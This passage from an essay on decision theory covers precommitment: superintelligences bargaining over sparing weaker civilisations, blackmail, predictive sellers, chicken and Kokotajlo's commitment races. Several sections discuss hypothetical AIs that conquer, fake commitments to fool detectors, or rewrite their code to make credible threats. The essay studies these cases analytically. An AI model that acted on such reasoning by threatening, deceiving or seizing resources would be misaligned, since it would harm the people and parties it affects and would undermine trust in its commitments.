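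Even the paperclip machine can gain if fighting is wasteful. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything. The winner would get 0.8 instead of 1, so an equal split gives it only 0.3 less than war would, and r has to exceed 0.6. How much a war would destroy depends on the weapons. Another reader, Luke Perrin, suggested that if a weak superintelligence could ruin nearly all of a strong one's star systems, the two would bargain almost as equals. If the weaker one could ruin only its own systems, it would be in a far worse position.

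Two machines that want different things can also gain from a deal, because each can give up what it has little use for. The story's averaging of goals relies on this. Oesterheld argues that, to get all the gains from trade, everyone should maximise the same weighted sum of all the collaborators' values. Treutlein agrees that they must maximise a shared sum to reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting somebody else, but he warns against choosing the weights by putting everyone's values on a common scale. That can leave some parties worse off than they would be without a deal, so they have no reason to join. He prefers to start from what each party would get without a deal and use bargaining theory to share out the gains.

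### Early arrivals

9-tsiak thinks it almost certain that something older exists, but a superintelligence that woke when the universe was young would think the opposite. A reader, Eponymous, argued that early arrivals would therefore expect to gain more by breaking the bargain, and that the terms would have to favour the older party. He thought that as superintelligences became better at estimating their rank and less averse to risk, the older ones might end up with all the gains.

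This objection also affects civilisations that arise late. A civilisation with a 90% chance of being the weaker would want to join, but it needs the early ones to spare it, and a civilisation with a 10% chance of being the weaker has no reason to do so. If every civilisation acts on what it knows about when it arose, only the late ones will join, and they will rarely be strong enough to have anyone to spare.

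Better terms for the strong can partly fix this. Suppose the stronger party leaves the weaker party only its home system, so that c is 0.01 and s is 0.2. An early arrival with a 10% chance of being the weaker party now expects to lose 0.009 and gain 0.02r, so it should join if r is above 0.45. Early arrivals may accept only a bargain that leaves the weak very little.

An early arrival also can't easily be sure that it is early. Older Brother describes two stars a thousand light years apart, whose civilisations seem about equally advanced. A superintelligence that emerges at one star sees the other as it was a thousand years ago, and a rival may have emerged there since. The older superintelligence may not be the stronger one, either. A reader called Jules expected a superintelligence to improve very quickly at first, then grow only as fast as it could take over new solar systems. If so, its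 starting location would matter more than its starting time.

Emil could go further and set aside everything he has learned, including his date of birth. He would then ask which policy looks best for a party in his position that doesn't know when it will wake. Whenever two civilisations meet, one is the weaker, so p would be one half, and early arrivals should be as merciful as late ones. But he has always known roughly how old the universe is, and it isn't obvious under an updateless theory whether that counts as an observation or as part of what he started with. If he keeps that knowledge, p is 0.1 and he raids.

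Naclador concluded that if very early superintelligences have little reason to be merciful, our existence suggests that there are none in our galaxy, or that none has reached us yet.

### Promises nobody can check

9-tsiak makes its promises to a model inside its own mind, and the model then switches itself off. No court or concern for reputation enforces these promises, so they are only intentions, and 9-tsiak can abandon them when it learns its rank. To bind itself, it would have to change its own program so that it couldn't attack a weaker party and couldn't reverse the change.

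Another reader, MartMart, suspected that superintelligences would keep the ability to break promises because it is so useful. Eponymous thought the outcome would depend on an arms race between those that fake commitments and those that detect the fakes. Naclador doubted that there would be anything to inspect, because artificial minds come from training and not from written instructions, and concluded that no such mind could prove to another that it wouldn't betray it. Someone replied, correctly, that a trained network is information just as a program is, but being able to read a network doesn't guarantee being able to predict what it will do.

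Suppose stronger parties spare 60% of the weaker ones that have really committed themselves, and mistakenly spare 30% of those that haven't. Then r is 0.3, and an unconditional commitment is only just worth making at even odds with the original s and c. If the fakers improve until 40% of them are spared, r falls to 0.2 and the commitment is no longer worth making.

But only the stronger party has to check. The weaker party would like to know whether the stronger is bound to be merciful, but it can't act on the answer. The stronger party has the weaker at its mercy and can examine it for as long as it likes, which should make faking a commitment harder than it is between equals.

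Checking is the most serious problem for Dora, because her r depends entirely on what a stronger party can find out about her. Ben's r doesn't depend on anyone reading his laws. If similar civilisations tend to choose alike, his decision is evidence about theirs even if no one observes him. But checking still matters for both Ben and Emil if the bargain is conditional, because a stronger party that spares only the committed must be able to recognise them.

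### Civilisations that have not yet built a rival

The second commitment protects creatures who have no superintelligence yet. 9-tsiak first refuses it, arguing that nonexistent beings have no leverage. Older Brother then threatens that, if it exists, it will destroy any superintelligence that wasn't committed to sparing Older Brother's makers even if Older Brother didn't exist yet.

9-tsiak objects that Older Brother would gain nothing by carrying out the threat, because once it exists, its makers have already survived long enough to build it. Older Brother replies that Parfit's hitchhiker is in the same position, and says that it will itself act as though its choices could determine whether it came to exist.

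A reader called Loquat found this unconvincing, because any superintelligence considering the matter already exists and nothing it does can undo that. A rival it prevents from existing will never be angry. So it might do best to make peace with the superintelligences it meets and conquer every civilisation that hasn't built one yet. Loquat compared this to companies colluding to control a market.

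The reply is that the threat comes from superintelligences that do exist and punish those who conquer young civilisations, not from the beings who never exist. If 9-tsiak expects to meet a punisher stronger than itself, then even Dora, in its place, would spare the young civilisations. But somebody has to be willing to punish, and Loquat pointed out that this could take a lot of resources, since a superintelligence may have grown strong by conquering many young civilisations. Dora would not start a war to avenge civilisations that had nothing to do with her. Emil would do so only if a policy of punishing looked worthwhile in advance, for example because it would have protected his own makers.

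*You're in Newcomb's Box*, an essay from an online discussion forum, considers whether precommitment could have protected the weaker civilisations. In the essay, a trustworthy being offers you two boxes with $100 in each, and you may take both or only the second. It then tells you that the god Prometheus designed you. Prometheus looked through blueprints for people and created only those he expected to take one box here. His predictions were very good but not perfect.

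Dora and Ben each take $200, because they know that they exist and their choice of boxes doesn't affect that. Emil takes $100 if he values his existence, because if his rule were to take both boxes, his blueprint would probably have stayed in the pile. A commenter on the essay imagined a much greater sacrifice, in which Prometheus created only people he expected to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. The commenter said he would take the million and be glad to be one of the god's rare mistakes. Like MacAskill in the case of the bomb, he judged the act by what he already knew rather than by how the policy looked in advance.

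The essay then replaces Prometheus with natural selection. Your ancestors had children, so perhaps you owe it to evolution to have as many as you can. The author wanted readers to refute this, and several did. Evolution passes on whatever helped your ancestors reproduce, but it doesn't predict what you will do, so having no children doesn't make it any less likely that you were born.

The same point counts against the second commitment. In the story, 9-tsiak spares every species without checking whether the machine that species will one day build would keep the bargain. The superintelligence of 2114 would therefore have existed whether or not it was going to be merciful, unless its reasoning affected what 9-tsiak concluded about superintelligences in general. It can say "I did" only if it shares enough of 9-tsiak's reasoning to count as having made the same decision. Naclador thought the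 superintelligence was overconfident, since it had no way of knowing that anyone had ever simulated it.

It is also unclear which unborn rivals the commitment protects. A reader called Seth observed that if an older superintelligence interferes with a young civilisation, that civilisation may build a different machine, which will owe its existence to the interference. A rule of honouring every machine that might have existed would require 9-tsiak both to interfere and not to interfere. In the forum discussion, someone else worried that almost any action prevents some possible mind from existing. The reply was that a superintelligence would favour minds that are more likely to exist or easier to satisfy. This gives the superintelligence a way to choose, but it leaves little protection for a young civilisation that is unlikely to build anything powerful.

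Loquat's alternative is a pact among the powerful that leaves out everyone else. Treutlein discusses the general problem that a compromise among many parties can be unstable when a smaller group would do better by making its own arrangement. In the story, only Older Brother's willingness to fight anyone who joins such a pact prevents it.

### Mercy with witnesses, and mercy as insurance

A simpler argument for treating the weak well doesn't require anyone to reason about simulations. Suppose there is a long line of civilisations, each of which discovers a weaker one and is later discovered by a stronger one. In every meeting, if the stronger takes what it wants, it gets 3 and the weaker gets 0. If it is considerate, both get 2. Every civilisation follows the rule of treating a weaker one at least as well as that one treated those below it.

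If a civilisation thinks there is a probability h that a stronger one will come along, being considerate is worth 2 + 2h and taking is worth 3, so it should be considerate if h is above one half. Dora can accept this because the next civilisation will see her record and respond to it. She doesn't have to bind herself, or decide before learning that she is stronger than her neighbour, because the argument depends only on the chance that she will meet a stronger one.

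Uncertainty about being the strongest isn't enough to make a civilisation spare weaker ones, though supporters of this argument usually appeal to it. With these payoffs, a civilisation that puts h at 40% will still raid. The rule also needs reliable witnesses, because the next civilisation can't treat raiders accordingly if they can hide what they did. If everybody knew which civilisation was last, Selten's induction would apply and they would all raid. Universal raiding is also an equilibrium, because no civilisation gains from a good record if nobody rewards it.

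Others compare mercy to insurance. Suppose each child in a selfish society has a one in ten chance of growing up enormously rich. At age ten, nearly all of them would agree that those who become rich must give up a millionth of their wealth to pay for everyone else's medical care. A rich adult would rather not pay, but the law can make her. Civilisations that haven't met have no court to enforce such an agreement, so they would have to bind themselves or reason like Emil.

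Civilisations that agree to spare weaker ones have one advantage over ordinary insurers. An insurer's customers might all claim at once, but when two civilisations meet, only one needs mercy and the other can give it. Some people have proposed a similar scheme for civilisations that may never meet, each of which might lose control of the intelligent machines it builds. The survivors would use a small part of their resources to give the machines that defeated the others something those machines want, in return for mercy. Critics reply that the danger may be too great for any civilisation of roughly our ability, in which case they would all fail and none could keep the agreement.

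Critics also object that the scheme attracts every civilisation that hasn't yet worked out how likely it is to need it, but a capable civilisation can work this out and may then find better uses for its resources. Supporters answer that this is why everyone should want to agree before thinking further, as the children should sign before they learn who will be rich. This gives a civilisation that follows CDT a reason to bind itself early, but no reason to join if it has already worked out that it is strong.

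## Robbers, blackmailers and the race to commit first

A weaker party can sometimes resist a stronger one without relying on its mercy. If the stronger party wants something that only the weaker one can hand over, such as the combination to a safe, it has to use threats, and threats achieve nothing against someone who won't respond to them.

In 1984, Derek Parfit described an extreme case that he named Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A robber breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. He threatens to start shooting the owner's children unless the owner opens a safe full of gold within five minutes. If the owner opens the safe, the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway, because they could identify his car. If the owner refuses, the robber will probably kill one child to show that he is serious.

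The owner drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. Soon he is telling the robber that he loves his children and would therefore like the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he asks for more. The robber can't make him open the safe, and the owner is unlikely to note down a number plate in this state, so the robber's best course is to run.

### What the drug changes

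The drug can protect the gold without giving the owner a false belief. He may know exactly what the robber will do next, but this knowledge no longer guides his actions. A false belief might also have protected the gold. If the drug had convinced him that the gun was a toy, he would have ignored the threat until the robber showed that the gun was real by firing at the ceiling.

The drug temporarily disposes him to act without regard to his reasons. It is also a bond, because he takes it to fix how he will respond to threats and can't reverse it. But unlike Anna's contract, it doesn't favour any particular act. He might open the safe on a whim, and the drug only ensures that threatening him doesn't make this more likely.

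He has to drink it before the shooting starts, and the robber has to see that it has worked. Under both CDT and EDT, he should drink it because doing so will change what the robber does. Emil, who chooses by policy, should probably drink it too. He may already be someone who ignores threats, but a robber who can't tell might shoot a child to find out.

Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, and that what the owner does under the drug is still irrational. He uses the case against the principle that if it was rational to acquire a motive and would be irrational to lose it, acting on it can't be irrational. The owner would be foolish to take an antidote while the robber is in the house, yet it is still mad for him to beg someone to shoot his children. A defender of Gauthier could answer that a drugged man isn't deliberating, so his acts can't show whether a useful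 way of deliberating makes acts rational.

### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

Suppose I say that I will do something unless you do as I ask. Parfit calls this a warning if my doing it would be worse only for you, and a threat if it would be worse for both of us. Now suppose a blackmailer demands $100 and says he will otherwise publish letters that would do his victim $500 of harm. Publishing would cost him $20 and gain him nothing, so this is a threat. He makes it credible by arranging for the letters to go out automatically unless he receives the money.

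Once the demand arrives, Dora, who follows CDT, and Ben, who follows EDT, each pay $100 to avoid losing $500, so both are worth blackmailing. They would do better if they had bound themselves to refuse and the blackmailer had known this before he made his demand.

How much better depends on the blackmailers. Suppose most of them first predict whether a victim will pay, and leave her alone if she won't. The rest threaten everybody regardless. Let f be the share who do this. If the predictions are always right, every blackmailer targets someone who pays, while only the indiscriminate ones target someone who refuses. For each blackmailer who considers them, the two kinds of victim can expect to lose:

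| Share who threaten regardless (f) | Victim who pays | Victim bound to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $0 |
| 0.1 | $100 | $50 |
| 0.2 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.5 | $100 | $250 |

Being bound to refuse is better only if $500 × f is less than $100, which means that fewer than one blackmailer in five is indiscriminate. In general, f must be smaller than the demand divided by the threatened harm. A commitment to refuse is therefore harder to justify against blackmailers who demand little and threaten great harm.

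Mistaken predictions also make refusal less attractive, because the selective blackmailers then sometimes threaten people who won't pay and overlook people who would. If they are right 90% of the time about both kinds of victim, refusal is better only if f is below one in eleven. If they are right less than five-sixths of the time, refusal is never better.

Anna has told her bank to block any payment to a blackmailer, and she can't withdraw the instruction. Carl would refuse to pay because he believes that blackmailers always publish the letters, even after being paid. Both are safe from a selective blackmailer who knows this about them. But Carl's belief is false, and the blackmailer has a reason to correct it, perhaps by introducing him to earlier victims who paid and whose letters are still private. Changing Anna's beliefs wouldn't get him any money, because her bank would still block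 the payment.

Emil refuses to pay if he thinks f is below one in five, even after the demand has arrived and he knows that refusing will cost him $400 more than paying. Dora thinks this is absurd, as Schwarz thought refusing was in the case where paying $1 would have saved the victim from ruin.

Blackmailers may not gain much from being indiscriminate. Each earns $100 from a victim who pays and loses $20 by carrying out a threat against one who refuses. They would all like at least a fifth of them to threaten everybody, because Emil would then start paying. But as long as some victims are like Anna, each blackmailer does better by leaving the indiscriminate threats to others.

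### Paying to avoid bad news

Ben can also lose money to someone who doesn't threaten him. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, a share-trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who has read the program's code and knows whether there is a scandal, sends it a message if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the program will respond to the message by paying the researcher $100 million. The message explains all this.

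If the program follows EDT, it reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, and refusing would mean there is one. Losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so it pays. But the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. If the researcher predicts perfectly, a program that pays can expect to lose:

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

A program that refuses has an expected loss of only $0.6 million. It receives the message only if there is a scandal, in which case it would have lost the $150 million anyway.

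Ben would therefore pay up to $99.6 million beforehand to be bound to refuse. Dora refuses without being bound, because she sees that paying can't prevent a scandal. Emil also refuses, because he compares the two rules before the message arrives. Soares and Fallenstein regard the case as evidence that EDT doesn't always identify the best available action. Several philosophers have tried to repair EDT by letting the agent reconsider partway through its deliberation, but Soares and Fallenstein judge these attempts largely unsuccessful.

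### A seller who predicts her customer

Dora is vulnerable to a different kind of trader. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller with two closed boxes, priced at $1 each. The customer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the customer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected the customer not to buy. She and the customer both believe that such predictions are right 75% of the time.

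Whichever box a customer buys, it contains money with a probability of only 25%. Buying is therefore worth

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Ben makes this calculation and keeps his dollar. Dora reasons that her choice can't change what is in the boxes. Let p₀ be her probability that the seller expected her to buy nothing, p₁ that the seller expected her to buy the left box, and p₂ that the seller expected her to buy the right one. In her opinion, the chances of finding money are:

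Left box: p₀ + p₂

Right box: p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two chances add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them is a half or more. The better box is therefore worth at least $1.50 to Dora, so she expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it.

If Dora notices that she leans towards the left box, she will think the money is probably in the right one and lean that way instead. But the seller may have foreseen that too. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that her box is probably empty.

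Now suppose that the sale is on Tuesday and the seller made her prediction on Sunday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel the sale if Dora pays her 20 cents. Dora knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday if she gets the chance, though perhaps not which one. On Monday she treats that purchase like any other event she can't control and expects it to lose her 25 cents, so she pays the 20 cents. She could have kept all her money by refusing both offers.

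Dora would pay any amount below 25 cents to be kept from the sale. The notary's contract in Newcomb's problem was valuable because it influenced the forecast. Here the forecast has already been made by Monday, and Dora, like Ulysses, only wants to restrain herself.

Letting Dora bind herself more freely on Monday wouldn't solve the problem. If she could commit to any plan, she would see that buying nothing is better than paying 20 cents. But she would still commit to buying a box, because the contents would already be fixed on Monday, just as they would be on Tuesday. Binding herself on Saturday, before the prediction, would be more useful, because she would then see that the seller will leave empty whichever box she commits to buying.

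### What a follower of CDT can reply

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the seller needs to predict Dora only slightly better than chance. If the seller is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3, and Dora will still buy while the seller makes a small profit on average. People are predictable enough for this in similar games. By October 2020, an online rock-paper-scissors program had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

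Tossing a coin would protect Dora if the seller couldn't predict how it would land. Each box would then have an even chance of containing money, and she would gain 50 cents on average. But under CDT, tossing a coin is never strictly better than buying the better-looking box. If the two boxes look equally good, she may toss a coin, but she may also just pick the left one. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one, and then, according to CDT, Dora shouldn't toss the coin.

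Another reply is that CDT isn't meant for such cases, just as a car isn't meant to be driven underwater and nobody judges it by how it performs there. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect few decision theorists to accept this, because the sale resembles Newcomb's problem, and followers of CDT are proud of their answer to that problem.

Dora has a better reply. When Ben walks away, the seller has probably predicted it and put $3 in each box, so Ben has probably turned down a $2 profit, whichever box he might have picked. This is the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it is just as good here. But Dora can't add that the problem rewards irrational people, as she could in Newcomb's problem, because the seller gives Ben nothing. Ben does better than Dora only because she pays to take part.

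*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* would defend CDT over the 20 cents by arguing that Dora on Monday doesn't control what she does on Tuesday, and is right to protect herself against it. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this defence less convincing here than in Newcomb's problem, where the two choices differ because the agent loses her influence over the forecast between them. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday. Even if the defence succeeds, it doesn't explain the original sale, which involves only one choice.

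Some followers of CDT might prefer to revise the theory. One revision allows only ratifiable choices, meaning choices that still look best to someone who knows she will make them. None of Dora's three options is ratifiable. If she knew she would buy one box, she would rather have the other, and if she knew she would buy nothing, she would rather have either box.

Under a second revision, she should follow the plan she would have committed to before the first choice in the story. This avoids the payment on Monday but not the purchase on Tuesday, and it makes irrelevant choices matter. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor studies her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Under this revision, she should take one box, because on Thursday she would have committed to it. Without the peppermint decision, her first choice would come after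 the prediction, so she should take both boxes.

The most promising revision lets Dora consider several sets of probabilities instead of one. On some sets the left box is probably empty, and on others the right one is. If she judges each option by the set that is worst for it, she buys nothing. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is $1,000 better on every set. But the revised theory is more cautious, and she may refuse two bets even though she knows one of them must be favourable. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to CDT in its usual form, but they leave open this kind of repair.

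### When both sides can commit

Like the victim and the customer, a blackmailer can bind himself, in his case by committing to threaten everyone whatever he predicts they will do. If Dora learns of this before she has bound herself, she will pay. If he learns that she is bound to refuse before he has bound himself, he has no reason to threaten her. Each therefore wants to commit, and have the other find out, before the other commits.

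The usual model is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Let the results for Dora be as follows, with the same results for the other driver from his side:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Dora swerves | 0 | −1 |
| Dora goes straight | 1 | −10 |

Neither action is dominant, because Dora should go straight if he swerves and swerve if he goes straight. If she pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where he can see it, he does best to swerve, and she gets 1. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

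Suppose that a driver who still has a wheel will swerve, whether or not the other has thrown his out. Let x be Dora's probability that the other driver throws his out without waiting to see what she does. She then compares:

Throw out the wheel: (1 − x) × 1 + x × (−10) = 1 − 11x

Keep it: −x

Throwing out the wheel is better if x, the chance that the other driver does the same, is below one in ten. If both drivers put x at 5%, each expects to gain 0.45 by throwing out the wheel and to lose 0.05 by keeping it, so both throw out their wheels and each loses 10. Neither miscalculated, but each would have kept the wheel if they had first seen the other's on the road.

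### Why it can hurt to think longer

Dora can avoid the crash by waiting to see what the other driver does. But if he knows that she always looks before she decides, he can safely throw out his steering wheel, and she will get −1.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this creates pressure to commit as early as possible. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters more. Between two such agents, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

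A player can be first in this sense before he has actually committed, if his opponent predicts the commitment and responds to it. Suppose Dora works out on Thursday that the other driver will remove his steering wheel on Friday, and decides to swerve. Her skill as a predictor makes her easy to exploit. She would have been better off if she had thought less about him, or if he had believed that she wouldn't think about him at all.

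A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 essay by Martín Soto, uses the game of chicken to show how hard it is to escape the race to commit first by thinking further. Imagine a program that always goes straight. If other drivers swerve when they meet it, you should turn yourself into such a program. If they foresee that you would swerve, they should turn themselves into one. So you shouldn't be someone who swerves, but if you always go straight, you are such a program too, and two such programs will crash if they meet.

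One way out is for Dora to go straight against a committed driver just often enough to make his commitment unprofitable. With these figures, a driver who throws out his wheel expects less than 0 if she goes straight more than one time in eleven. If she does so one time in ten, his expected result is −0.1, but hers falls from −1 to −1.9. This policy is good only if drivers learn of it before they commit. Dora would also have to bind herself to it, because under CDT she should swerve every time once she sees a driver's wheel on the road.

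Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with artificial intelligences that can rewrite themselves. Critics doubt that they would be foolish enough to make disastrous commitments. He replies that they might commit before becoming wise, because committing early is an advantage. Others point out that people rarely carry out costly threats. He answers that people can't usually make lifelong commitments at will, whereas a program might do so by altering its code, and its commitments might be easier to believe. He also notes that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars where nobody can restrain them. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, but he thinks it deserves more thought because so much is at stake.

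### Commitments with conditions

Two drivers can avoid the crash if each commits to going straight unless the other has made the same commitment, in which case a coin decides who swerves. This resembles the programs that let the two villages refrain from raiding. The commitment protects each driver against a bully, and neither loses much when the two meet. But it works only if the drivers can read each other's commitments and the conditions are compatible.

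*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example of two artificial intelligences that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When they meet, their commitments lock them into a war.

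The two standards can give different answers, as when two villages must divide 100 acres of pasture and get nothing if they fight. The western village can use all of it, but the eastern one has only enough sheep for 50 acres. The Nash solution gives each village 50 acres. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the west about 67 and the east 33, so that each gets two thirds of what it could use. Suppose each village favours the standard that gives it more land, and has bound itself to fight anyone who asks for more than that standard allows. They will then fight, although both meant only to resist unfair demands.

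They can reduce the damage by punishing less often. If the west demands 67 acres, the east only has to fight a little more than a quarter of the time. The west would then get slightly under 50 acres on average, so it would have done better to accept an equal split. The villages would still waste some of the pasture, but far less than if they always fought.

Another proposal is to give every commitment a waiting period before it becomes binding. When the period ends, whoever made the commitment can confirm or withdraw it after seeing what the others have done. This would save two drivers who threw out their steering wheels at the same moment, provided they could get the wheels back. But it can also start a new race to confirm first, and it works only if everyone agrees to the procedure and nobody has already made a binding commitment outside it.

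### Harmless substitutes for threats

The parties could make clashes less destructive instead of preventing them. A safe Pareto improvement changes how a conflict plays out so that, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone, no party ends up worse off and some may end up better off. Suppose the two drivers send robots to drive for them, with instructions to treat a crash as a loss of 10. They then fit both cars with automatic brakes, which the robots ignore when deciding whether to swerve. The robots make the same choices as they would without the brakes, but if neither swerves, the cars stop in time.

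The robots must still treat the crash as real. If they took the brakes into account, both would go straight every time, and the drivers would have changed the game instead of making it safer.

A blackmail victim could try something similar by arranging to care about a worthless vase as much as she cares about her letters. The blackmailer then threatens to smash the vase. If she would have paid to protect the letters, she pays to protect the vase, and he earns as much as before. If she would have refused, he smashes the vase and she loses nothing of value.

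Dora can't do this just by announcing it. Once a blackmailer threatens the vase, she will remember that it is worthless and refuse to pay. If he foresees this, he will go back to threatening the letters. To make the substitute work, she needs a bond or a real change in what she wants. She must also make sure that it doesn't attract more blackmailers, for example because smashing a vase is less likely to lead to prison. This remedy doesn't replace precommitment, but it may make failed threats much less harmful. It is still under development, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published a research agenda on it in April 2026.

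### Does an updateless theory end the race?

Emil might seem to have no need to race to commit first. He can learn that the other driver has thrown out his steering wheel and still go straight, if that was part of the best policy. In the discussion of Soto's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent should never be afraid of information, because learning something just means reacting to it as one's earlier self would have wanted. Others then can't use knowledge to manipulate such an agent, unless they punish it simply for knowing.

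Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn, but says it must still decide in advance which of its actions will depend on what it learns. If Emil's choice depends on what the other driver does, he can avoid a crash, but a bully can exploit him. A fixed choice protects him from bullies, but he may crash. Which policy is better depends on what he believed about other drivers at the start.

Suppose Emil starts out believing that only 5% of drivers go straight whatever happens, and that the rest will swerve if he is committed. His best policy is then to go straight whatever he sees. If he meets another updateless driver who started with the same beliefs about drivers in general, they crash. If each had known that the other used the same procedure, both would have expected to reach the same decision and avoided the crash. But updateless drivers who reason differently or start with different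 beliefs can't count on this, so each may follow the policy that seems best to him and still crash.

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent machines to be clever enough to coordinate. Soto compares coordination to beating a copy of yourself at Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve, because the copy improves too. More intelligent machines will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more for themselves. They might improve faster at cooperating, but Soto has not found the arguments for this convincing. He still thinks it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe in practice, because of real agents' habits and values.

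Another commenter suggests a compromise in which an agent sets aside what it observes, as Emil does with the transparent boxes, but always acts on what it works out by reasoning. Thinking would then never hurt the agent, so it would have no motive to commit before thinking. The commenter accepts that it would lose some of the benefits of a fully updateless theory, for example in a version of counterfactual mugging that depends on an unknown mathematical fact instead of a coin. Soto objects that the line between observing and reasoning is unclear, and that other agents may keep exploiting those who draw it. For example, if Dora works out that another driver is bound to go straight, and she always acts on her reasoning, she will still swerve.

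*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) deals with commitments that an agent made before it had thought of some relevant possibility. When the agent becomes aware of that possibility, it revises the beliefs it started with and asks which plan those revised beliefs would have favoured. A driver who had never imagined that a steering wheel could come off could reconsider when she saw one in the road. She would choose the policy that would have looked best if she had known about removable wheels from the start, whereas Dora simply responds to the wheel.

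This can correct commitments an agent made in ignorance, but the agent must still choose between firmness and flexibility. The revised beliefs may still favour going straight, and two open-minded drivers may revise their beliefs differently. An opponent might also try to weaken a commitment by pointing out possibilities that favour him. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and later wrote that he was glad he had been unable to commit himself to anything.
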